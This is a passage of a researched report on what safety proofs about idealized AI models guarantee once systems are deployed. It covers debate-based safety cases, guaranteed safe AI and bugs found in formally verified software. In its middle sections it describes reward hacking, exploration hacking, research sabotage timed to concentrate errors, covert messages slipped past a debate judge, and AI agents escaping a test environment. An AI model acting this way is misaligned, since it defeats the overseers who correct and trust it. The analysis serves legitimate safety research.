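# Safety proofs on idealized models of AI systems: what survives when the deployed system differs

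## What does a safety proof about an AI system prove?

A safety proof about an AI system is a mathematical argument that the system cannot do some particular harmful thing. Developers can train an AI system to behave well, but training only makes good behaviour more likely, and tests cover only the cases that somebody tried. A proof covers every case at once, which makes it attractive for systems that spend money, run code or steer vehicles. But no one can write down the whole of a running AI system together with its servers, its users and the outside services it calls. The proof therefore concerns a simplified mathematical description of them, the *idealized model*. The thing that has to be safe is the *deployed system*: the AI system as it runs, with its hardware, software, users and environment. Whatever the idealized model omits or gets wrong makes up the *unmodeled remainder*. (Machine-learning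 researchers also call a trained neural network a "model". Here the word means the mathematical description only.)

Suppose an assistant books a family's holiday and may spend at most 2,000 euros. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses a similar example to present a framework in which an AI agent must attach a machine-checkable proof to every action it requests. In a simplified version, a ledger holds the running total *b* of all payments, and a gate allows a payment of *q* euros only if *b* + *q* is at most 2,000. We can prove that *b* never exceeds 2,000. It starts at zero, each payment that passes the gate leaves it at 2,000 or less, and nothing else changes it. So *b* stays within the limit after any number of payments in any order, even if the assistant is trying to overspend.

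The booking service might add a 2 percent fee that the ledger does not record. After twenty payments of 100 euros, the ledger would then show 2,000 euros while the family had paid 2,040, even though the proof contains no mistake.

### The form of the argument

Written out in full, the argument from the proof to the family's bank account has three steps:

1. The idealized model M satisfies the specification S, the formal statement of what counts as safe behaviour.
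2. The deployed system W matches M in every respect that the proof relies on.
3. Therefore W satisfies S.

The first step is mathematics, and a computer can check it. The second, the *adequacy claim*, is empirical, and checking it means examining the actual booking services, payment providers and servers. M doesn't have to match them in every detail. The ledger proof uses no facts about hotels, so M can represent hotels very crudely. But the proof does assume that every charge to the family passes through the ledger, and the fee violates that assumption.

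Ciliberto and colleagues split the adequacy claim into three parts that different people can take responsibility for. *Coverage* means that the model allows every change of state that the running software can produce. It may also allow others, in which case engineers call it an over-approximation. *Fidelity* means that the system's records continue to describe the world correctly while it runs. *Adequacy*, in their narrower sense, means that any world matching a compliant set of records is safe. They prove that if all three hold, the proof checker is sound, and the gate software runs as designed, then both the ledger and the world stay safe.

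Their own ledger deals with the fee. For each payment instruction *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the amount reserved in the ledger, *u*ⱼ the spending limit that the payment provider has issued, and *a*ⱼ the amount actually charged. The software reserves before it asks the provider for anything, so *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ. If the provider also guarantees *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ, with fees and retries inside the limit, then adding up over all instructions gives

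Σ *a*ⱼ ≤ Σ *r*ⱼ ≤ 2,000.

That is an improvement, because one written guarantee from one provider replaces an open-ended worry about fees. But the guarantee still depends on a company that neither the family nor the programmers control. If a provider lets charges run slightly over the limit, the ledger has to reserve the limit plus that tolerance, so somebody has to know what the tolerance is.

Current proofs about AI agents carry similar conditions. *Containment Verification* (2026) gives a machine-checked guarantee about what an AI agent can do to the outside world, provided every external effect passes through a verified boundary. Its state machine leaves out concurrency, timing, hardware behaviour and side channels (leaks of information through, say, power use), and no formal proof connects the state machine to the running software at those levels. The guarantee also doesn't cover truthfulness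 or manipulation, because the boundary checks actions without interpreting what the AI system's words mean.

### Program, model and world

Computer scientists were arguing about this well before there were AI agents. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a talk for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, opens with a false alarm from October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The station's radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Officers held off on retaliating, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

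Smith drew a picture with the program on the left, the world on the right and a model in between. Program verification deals with the link between program and model. It shows that the program and its specification, two formal descriptions in the model's terms, agree with each other. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations also deal with this link, since programmers build them from the same model. A proof about the Thule software could have been flawless even though the model left out the moon. Smith thought nobody had a theory of the link between model and world.

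Smith's point limits what a proof can establish by itself, but it leaves open how good the evidence for the right-hand link can get. The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument against program verification as such. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that this argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us abandon testing altogether. The reply seems right, since every model makes simplifying assumptions, including those in physics, and theorems about such models still tell us a great deal about the world.

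### Three gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most usable recent account of where a system that has been checked against a specification can still go wrong. It focuses on software written by AI agents, but the account applies to any system checked this way.

- The *requirement gap* lies between what people want and what the specification states.
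- The *model gap* lies between the idealized model and the world.
- The *evaluation gap* opens when a check passes a system that violates the specification in some case the model already allows.

Smith illustrates the requirement gap with a program that must take a number C and return A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program proved correct may return 1 and 14. If the requirement rules out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. The same gap occurs in machine-checked mathematics. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind.

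The problem with the fee can lie in either the specification or the model. If the specification is "recorded payments stay under 2,000", it doesn't capture what the family wants, which is a requirement gap. If it is "total charges stay under 2,000", but total charges equal recorded payments in the model, the specification is fine and the model is wrong. These two mistakes need different repairs. There would be an evaluation gap if the model allowed two payments to arrive at the same moment, the gate mishandled that case, and the testers only ever sent payments one by one.

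A sound proof closes the evaluation gap because it covers every case the model admits. It does nothing to close the model gap, and Krentsel and colleagues give a reason close to Smith's. Reasoning inside M cannot show whether M has left out something that matters, because that depends on what is outside M. One can enlarge M to include fees, but the same problem then applies to the enlarged M. The world can also change after M is built, since a service with no fees today may introduce them in the spring. The requirement gap is also hard to close, because people often recognise a bad outcome even though they could not have stated beforehand the rule it breaks.

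They allow exceptions. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and if the only requirement is the right sum under fixed Boolean logic, both outer gaps close completely. They reopen if the requirements include heat, timing or power consumption. For open and changing settings, the claim is that nobody can *certify* the gaps closed. This doesn't rule out bounding them, which is a weaker aim but often enough. The gaps matter more when something searches for them, as an AI agent does when it scores well on a check by exploiting what the check omits ("reward hacking").

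### Why a proof can do what tests cannot

If proofs leave two gaps standing, one might ask why anyone bothers with them. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, answer with some elementary logic. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken the specification. Anyone can check a single case by running the program. Safety is the claim that no case at all is bad:

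Safe(P): for every x and every s, not Viol(P, x, s).

Logicians call a universal claim of this form Π₁. Its denial, that some x and s produce a violation, is Σ₁, and one bad run proves it. No finite number of clean runs proves the universal claim, because an untested input may still produce a violation. Kang and Kim show that, under mild conditions on the specification, any computable method of choosing test inputs, with any computable rule for when to stop, will report "no violation found" on infinitely many unsafe programs. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle one could check every state, but a machine with *n* bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, which is too many to check in practice.

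A proof avoids this problem because it doesn't go through the cases. It relies on an *invariant*, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. In the budget proof, the invariant was "*b* is at most 2,000". Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no general procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but it still allows a proof for one particular program, although some safe programs will have no proof in a given theory.

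Kang and Kim set a strict standard, by which a statement is either assured by a derivation or not assured at all. A million uneventful bookings would not prove that a booking will never go wrong, but they would still give the family decent grounds to expect the next one to go well, so long as it resembles the others. For many purposes, a low failure rate is enough for a safety argument.

### Where the risk goes

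Once someone has proved Safe(P), Kang and Kim find the remaining risk in four places.

The *verifier*, the program that checks the proof, is software and can have bugs. Release 4.34.0 of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three flaws found by adversarial AI testing. An AI agent had used one of them to produce two separate "proofs" of a false statement.

The proof also relies on the *consistency of the theory* in which it takes place. If the theory is consistent, any safety statement it proves is true. If Safe(P) were provable while some run broke the specification, stepping through that run would give a proof of the violation, and the theory would contradict itself. Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency, so relying on it still takes some trust. Mathematicians have examined this assumption for a century, and every other proof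 in the theory relies on it too.

The requirement gap also applies to the *mathematical definitions*. If Viol does not capture what people mean by harm, Safe(P) can be true without showing that P avoids harm.

The last requirement is the *fit of the model*, meaning that the deployed system must be unable to do anything that the model cannot do. Kang and Kim think that proofs can share everything except this fit, which every new deployment tests again. They slightly overstate how far definitions can be shared, since a new system often needs a new specification too. But a recent incident supports their emphasis on fit. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an isolated OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim attribute the failure to a difference between the environment its testers thought they had and the one actually deployed.

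### Three ways for a model to be wrong

A model can fail to fit a system in several ways that call for different remedies. In the earlier example, if the programmers do include the fee, the model has the family paying (1 + *r*) times each payment, with *r* at 2 percent. When the assistant makes twenty payments of 95 euros, 1,900 in all, the model predicts a bill of 1,938 euros.

If the true rate is 3 percent, the bill is 1,957. This is an error in a *parameter*. The model has the right form but one wrong number, which a few receipts will correct.

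Suppose instead that the service charges a flat 6 euros per payment. The bill is now 2,020 euros, which is over the limit. The fee is about 6.3 percent of a 95-euro payment but 0.3 percent of a single 1,900-euro payment. No value of *r* fits both, so the error is in the model's *structure*. Statisticians call a model *misspecified* when no member of its assumed family is the true one. Collecting more receipts will only settle *r* on the least bad wrong value. Engineers use *model-form uncertainty* for doubt about a model's structure rather than its parameter values.

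The hotel's free trial of a membership scheme might also renew itself a month later and bill the family's card. Nobody thought of that, so the model has no variable for it and the programmers are not gathering data on it. Comparing the model's predictions with the receipts won't reveal the problem before the bill arrives. The moon over Thule was an *omission* of this kind. Smith did not blame it on sloppiness, because every model has to leave out almost everything and its designers cannot list what they have failed to imagine.

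A developer who relies on a proof must address all of this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The proof supports one claim in the case. The adequacy claim needs separate evidence, and "the service may add fees" is a *defeater*, a reason why that step might fail. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that the accuracy of models is the central issue in such arguments about AI. Their main example is a self-driving car with a guard that checks each planned manoeuvre against the car's model of the road. Engineers can verify the guard by traditional methods, but the model comes from a machine-learned perception system. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a strict engineering view, on which nobody can give strong assurance that this model is accurate. One of their remedies is to narrow the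 setting until a much simpler model is enough. Their example is an emergency brake with a basic radar, assured only for forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The brake offers nothing outside those conditions, and it can cause a rear-end collision by stopping hard.

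## Which AI safety arguments depend on an idealized model?

The holiday ledger is small enough that a careful programmer could list most of its proof's assumptions. Proposed proofs about far more capable AI systems assume much more. An argument from the UK AI Security Institute idealizes training. Its central theorem is about two players in a game, and the argument holds only if training produces AI systems that play like those players. "Guaranteed safe AI", a research agenda from 2024, idealizes the world in which the AI system acts. Other theorems, such as the Bayesian bounds on harm and the results about AI systems that let people switch them off, idealize the AI system's beliefs.

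### Debate as a way of training

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, imagine an AI system slightly better than people at AI research, working inside an AI company. They want to argue that it will not sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. The system runs for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, and in that time does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then hands over something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. (A second copy, which answers researchers' questions but cannot run code, needs an argument of its own.)

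The developers can't easily tell a good paper from a subtly false one, so they can't easily reward the system for honesty, by which Buhl and colleagues mean giving correct answers. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate to address this problem. A second AI system of similar ability attacks the first one's answer, a judge picks the winner, and reinforcement learning strengthens the winning behaviour. In an example from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the first system submits a large change to some software and the second reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function, the reviewer picks out one call to a library, the first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can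 check that last claim quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

A complete debate would follow up every argument and counterargument, with a human judgement at the end of each branch. That would require too many judgements to be practical, so the debaters follow a single branch. The hope is that strong debaters choose their branch as if they had foreseen the others, much as one game of Go between strong players gives some evidence about which moves were best.

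Buhl and colleagues build their safety case on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate global equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain much by switching to any other way of playing.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system errs on at most a fraction ε′ of questions.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a somewhat higher limit ε.
4. In this setting, an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

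### What the theorem covers

Most of the mathematics supports the claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct. In earlier forms of debate, this claim could fail because of the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Let *x* be the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that *x* is not prime, but Alice, a dishonest debater, says it is. She divides the numbers below *x* into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. Her opponent Bob knows that some of these claims must be false, but he loses the debate because he cannot say which ones without factoring *x*, a task so hard that RSA encryption relies on it.

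Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's role to *estimator*. Alice, now the *prover*, breaks her answer into *q* subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. After *d* levels, a human judges whatever is left. In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses the same amount. The rewards and losses grow each round so that a late contradiction outweighs all the earlier rounds combined.

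Bob therefore no longer needs to find the flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither player can tell which, he gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she does this again in the next round, he is off by at most 0.01, so she gains almost nothing from obfuscation.

For honest arguments to win, though, the theorem needs two assumptions. *Provability* means that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim her argument raises. *Stability* means that small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. Formally, a step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer flips with probability at most δ, the conclusion flips with probability at most ρδ, however the flips are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies favour. A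 quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps that must all be right is much less stable, with a ρ of 100. If exactly one step is always wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, every step is 99 percent reliable but the conclusion is never established.

The result about equilibria assumes, for a chosen tolerance τ, that provability and stability each hold on all but a fraction τ/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, and that each player's reward is less than τ/ρᵈ⁺¹ below the best that player could get. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5τ of the questions correctly, so ε′ can be 5τ.

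With the drug example's ρ of 4, three levels of debate and a τ of 1 percent, the theorem guarantees an error rate below 5 percent. The guarantee requires that each assumption fail on at most one question in 25,600 (1 percent divided by 4⁴) and that the players come within about 0.00004 of their best reward. Each further level of debate makes these conditions four times stricter. The conditions are sufficient, so trained systems might do well without meeting them, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

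The part of the result that matters most for safety needs neither assumption. Whatever Alice does, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward down to

P(Alice is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. So lying doesn't pay. If Alice can only find unstable arguments for a true answer, she fails to win with them too, and the cost falls on usefulness.

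Barnes was not persuaded that this deals with the original problem. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the work for other researchers, she praised the formal achievement. But she had always seen the difficulty as distinguishing honest, complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a protocol can be safe without doing this if it rejects both. She also noted that stability excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She was writing about an earlier definition of stability, but the present one has much the same effect. For example, with a ρ of 100 and three levels, ρᵈ⁺¹ is 100 million. Irving agreed that the work leaves open how often stable arguments exist in practice. He added that Bob must know roughly what Alice knows, because if Alice is a very different or stronger system, she may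 find arguments that Bob cannot handle.

The definition changed because the first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the earlier ones, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Chen, Li and Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version with others, found and fixed the mistake. Buhl and colleagues had published their safety case more than a year earlier, expecting a proof to follow. This mathematical error is separate from the usual worry about a safety proof, which is what its model leaves out.

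Buhl and colleagues offer no evidence that real research questions are stable, and they leave the box for it in their diagram blank.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

The theorem shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not that ordinary training would find anything like him. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because every step requires the true answers.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence here. A developer could argue that training has settled by showing that further training brings little further reward and that the outputs look roughly sensible. It is harder to argue that training has settled in the right place. Equilibria of this kind are easy to compute in small games that can be written out as a table, but debate between AI systems is not such a game. Training might also get stuck at a point where small changes don't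 help but larger ones would, and Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence against that.

Their main worry is *exploration hacking*. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the system tries, so a system could protect its habits by never trying the alternatives. A debater might avoid certain good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, conclude that this is a possible failure mode for sufficiently capable AI systems. The safety case therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the system has not passed up large rewards, but nobody knows how to get a robust one. The other blank evidence box is for the claim that exploration hacking is the *main* way for training to miss the equilibrium, which Buhl and colleagues call mostly a hunch.

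Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could check whether training has worked by looking at Alice's average reward, which should fall below a known threshold if she cannot support her answers with stable arguments that she understands. However, the threshold assumes that her opponent, Bob, is close to the best possible, and Alice can also earn a high reward because Bob is badly trained.

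In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the protocol end to end. They used small open-weight networks, mostly with one billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. A stronger AI system stood in for the human at the end of each debate. Training improved almost nothing, with the estimator's accuracy wavering around 60 percent and the prover's average reward staying mostly below zero. In a sample transcript from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave numbers near 0.5 throughout.

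Guan and Hou say this doesn't refute the theory, and that seems right. The prover hardly moved from its starting point, so the experiment never came near an equilibrium where the theorem's prediction could be tested. They also call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, but their evidence doesn't establish that. They kept the debates shallow because they lacked computing power, did not measure obfuscation, and trained the estimator directly towards the true answers instead of letting it play for reward. They do show that a developer cannot assume that training will reach equilibrium just because the incentives point towards it.

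*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat encouraging results from a much larger experiment with a simpler form of debate. The experiment trained a Gemini system at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini system as the judge. When the trained system only submitted solutions, it soon learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic also attacked each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 and then stayed high. Training against the known answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

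The critic, however, needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces this kind of exploitation by default. The players may have been approaching an equilibrium of the game they were playing, but that game had a biased judge, and the theorem doesn't describe such games.

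### The judge

The theorem treats human judgement as an *oracle*, which the debaters can question and whose answers count as the truth. This is a reasonable way to study the rest of the protocol, but a safety case that uses the theorem has to assume that human judges are accurate in the deployed system.

Buhl and colleagues split the requirement for good human input into two parts. People's judgements must have only limited systematic error, and the simulated judge that replaces them during training must imitate them with only limited systematic error. They expect random mistakes to cancel out over many debates, but a shared bias does not. A developer could test people's judgements on mathematics questions with known answers, though the result may not carry over to questions without known answers. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

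In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. They set up the experiment so that about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief, then showed participants a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. Results were mixed when weaker AI systems were the judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be chance.

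This is good news for debate as a method, since people did correct their beliefs. But 57.6 percent on a choice between two options is very weak support for treating human judgement as the truth. The comparison is a little unfair, because these judges had to decide a whole question after three short turns a side, whereas people in the safety case judge only the narrow claims at the ends of branches. Those claims should be easier, but somebody has to measure how much easier, on questions like those the system will face. The mixed results for AI judges are also relevant to the plan to simulate human judges, although a weaker AI system giving its own opinion differs from one trained to predict what people would say.

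*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal than a single adviser or the answer alone, in fields where the result can be checked. It treats convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments as further assumptions of the safety case, and an accurate signal would not settle them.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines what else a debate can communicate to the judge, even if the judge always reaches the right verdict. It analyses an earlier protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and the judge rejects a disputed report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance. A debater can lean slightly to one side within the tolerance every time. Each report passes, and the verdict is still likely to be right, but the reports together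 can carry a hidden message, and the information in it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking for persistent leaning across several rounds, which limits these hidden messages but does not rule them out.

This is what Krentsel and colleagues call a requirement gap. The specification requires correct answers, while the company wants its researchers not to be misled. Buhl and colleagues notice that, similarly, a research paper could contain only true statements chosen to mislead its readers.

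### Errors after deployment

Even if the debaters have reached an equilibrium and make few errors, the questions in deployment may differ from those in training, and a system may have behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues respond to these problems by having the developers continue training throughout deployment. The developers put every answer and action to debate and retrain the system every *k* steps.

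If debate rewarded exactly the right behaviour, then over *T* decisions the system would fall short of a perfectly aligned one by at most about *hk*√*T*, up to a constant factor, where *h* is the most harm that any single decision can do. The bound on the loss per decision would therefore shrink towards zero as *T* grows. If debate lets through a fraction ε′ of errors, the bound gains another term, *h*ε′*T*, because retraining can correct drift but not mistakes that the judge keeps rewarding. This term stays the same size per decision however long the training goes on.

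The case therefore needs *h* to be small, and it relies on the low-stakes setting for this. Because nobody knows where the judge's errors lie, Buhl and colleagues assume that the system uses each one to do as much damage as it can. They then argue that sabotaging a paper would take some number *Z* of bad actions, and that the system cannot fit that many into one run. They support this by calculating the expected number of bad actions.

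Knowing the expected number of bad actions may not be enough. If a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1 percent and *Z* is 50, the system takes ten bad actions per run on average. If errors were independent, fifty in one run would practically never happen. But a system that takes no bad actions in four runs out of five and fifty in the fifth has the same error rate. A system trying to sabotage research would have a strong reason to concentrate its errors in this way. The developers reset the datacentre to stop errors from adding up across runs, but this does not help when all the errors fall in one run.

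As a further check, a copy of the system trained as a reviewer debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. This catches occasional lapses, but the same blind spot in the judge can let the paper pass every debate.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can currently make a strong alignment argument of this kind, and that the low-stakes claim will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Their work is useful because it shows where the argument is weak. A developer who announced that "debate provably leads to honesty" would be citing only one of the four claims, and that claim would hold only for stable questions and unbiased judges.

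### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the idealization is in the description of what the AI system's actions do. The argument depends on that description being good enough, but not on the system having reached any particular state in training.

They too start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A driverless car's record of a million safe miles can become outdated if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer the example of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade after engineers understood the theory.

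The framework has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, so it is an idealized model in this report's sense. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate can be an absolute proof, a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that becomes exact as computation increases. The framework also allows several world models at once, or a probability distribution over them.

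Their definition adds the condition that the world model should cover *all* potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of including too much where feasible. This condition is the adequacy claim, and the certificate does not show that a given world model meets it.

The specification has the same problem. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system should never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Formalizing this rule requires definitions of harm and causation. Theoretical proposals exist for both, but Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither is easy to formalize in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or settling for a definition of harm that fits one particular context.

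### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argues that verification mostly cannot provide guarantees about physical systems. It works by deduction from a complete set of rules, which chemistry and biology lack. Even if they had one, a proof would require accurate data about the starting conditions, and nobody can collect enough of it in a messy physical setting. Dickson allows that guarantees about rough approximations over short periods might be possible.

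Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a related objection with an example from biology, which is a hard case for the whole approach. Proving that a newly designed molecule will harm nobody would require a world model that represents the human body accurately enough to rule out every damaging reaction, in people of every age and state of health. Drug companies run clinical trials because no such model exists. New molecules are also the kind of product for which people would want a very capable AI system.

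Steve Omohundro, one of the co-authors of the guaranteed-safe paper, and a later post written in response to the critics do not answer by promising a model of everything. Their replies aim to make the modelling task smaller:

- **Narrow domains.** A proof might cover a single device or piece of software instead of society at large.
- **Conservative models.** Where the facts are uncertain, the model can allow for more bad outcomes than reality does.
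- **Several hypotheses.** The verifier can demand that an action be safe under every model that still fits the evidence.
- **Gated outputs.** The AI system can work in isolation, with only certain checked results allowed out.

These replies help, but each has limits. Bloomfield and Rushby narrowed the domain to an emergency brake, which gives assurance about the brake but not about the rest of the car. A conservative model can be sound even in biology if it treats every untested molecule as dangerous, but the verifier will then reject useful molecules along with harmful ones. Keeping several hypotheses protects against error only if at least one of them includes the danger, and the Bayesian bounds on harm face the same difficulty. If all the programmers of the holiday ledger had overlooked the membership scheme, all their models would have approved the booking.

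Gating is the most interesting of the four because it changes what one has to model. If an AI system can affect the outside world only by handing over a piece of software with a proof attached, one has to model the gate and the effects of what passes through it, but not the thoughts or plans that led to it. Those effects are easy to describe for a sorting program, but for a molecule's recipe, one has to model the biology again. The gate is also part of a deployed system, with hardware, configuration and people who maintain it, as the escape from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 showed.

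The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. The critics' objection allows for proofs about software and other well-understood artefacts, and the defenders accept that every guarantee is relative to a world model. They disagree about how much of what people want from advanced AI falls within domains where such a model is possible. On open-ended biology and social life, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds seem to have the stronger argument, because the defenders' replies rely on avoiding those areas or forbidding nearly everything in them. The approach could still be worth the effort for a large amount of software, hardware and industrial control.

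The main public attempt to put the idea into practice has moved in that direction. Dalrymple led the programme, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan in early 2024 was to demonstrate that frontier AI could bring real economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. Technical Area 2 of the programme was to fund a dedicated team to develop the machine-learning capabilities that the approach needs. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. The programme's leaders had come to expect that ordinary progress in frontier AI would soon supply many of those capabilities, and they thought they would more likely than not have selected nobody.

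That decision was about who should build the AI, so it leaves open whether anyone can model the world. ARIA put its effort into Technical Area 1 instead. In 2026 Nora Ammann took over as programme director, and ARIA announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme would shift towards applications, probably beginning with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and that it planned to turn its tools into open infrastructure. In both fields, people designed most of what the world model has to describe, and records of those designs usually exist.

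## Where do formally verified systems fail in use?

Software is a good test of what proofs are worth, because programmers have been proving programs correct for years and other people have then run those programs and tried to break them. Testers have found very few mistakes in the parts that the proofs cover, but a good many in the *trusted computing base*, which is everything a proof assumes to be correct: the specification, the proof checker, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware.

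### Three verified distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes of distributed systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay in agreement even when machines crash or messages are lost. The rules they follow, called the *protocol*, are notoriously hard to program correctly. Each prototype came with a machine-checked proof that its code implemented its protocol correctly.

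The team read the code, ran the systems under simulated network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the code that joins the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. The team found no bugs in the protocols, although it spent more than eight months looking for them.

One of the Chapar bugs involves *causal consistency*, which Chapar is meant to guarantee. It means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Suppose Anna sets an entry called "question" to "none" and then changes it to "Where shall we meet?" Ben reads the question on another server and writes "At the station" under "answer". Carla, on a third server, should never see Ben's answer without Anna's question.

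Chapar's servers send each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that sometimes delivers a packet twice. If Anna's first update, "none", reaches Carla's server again after everything else has arrived, the server checks whether it has applied every update that this one depends on. It has, because the update is old, so it applies "none" again and overwrites the question. When Carla reads "At the station" and looks up what Ben was answering, she finds "none".

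The developers replied that causal consistency holds as long as the network behaves as their proof assumes. Their theorem is correct, but UDP doesn't behave that way, so the claim that the proof's model matches the real network was false.

A bug in Verdi is a partial exception to the clean record of verified code. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the lead server ran a short function to list the missing requests. The function came directly from proved code, but it called itself once per entry until it ran out of stack memory and crashed the lead server. The proof covered what the function returns, but not how much memory it needs.

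Other bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet shipped a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on launch. Another tool, which should have detected the crash, stopped processing the output before it reached the crash message. It then reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false.

IronFleet's specification did not require that each request take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the handling of duplicate requests by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers didn't count this as a bug because they interpreted the property they were proving more weakly. Even so, the specification omitted a guarantee that most programmers who use such a library expect.

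Each faulty layer was only a few hundred lines long, which makes testing practical. The team built a test kit that duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes, and checks whether the verifier rejects broken programs. The kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues went through a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555 reports. They warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. It still seems fair to give the proofs some credit, since mature products had protocol bugs and a long, deliberate search of the verified prototypes found none. The study is weaker evidence that the shim layer is riskier than the operating system or the hardware, because the team didn't look for bugs in those.

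### A compression library and a compiler

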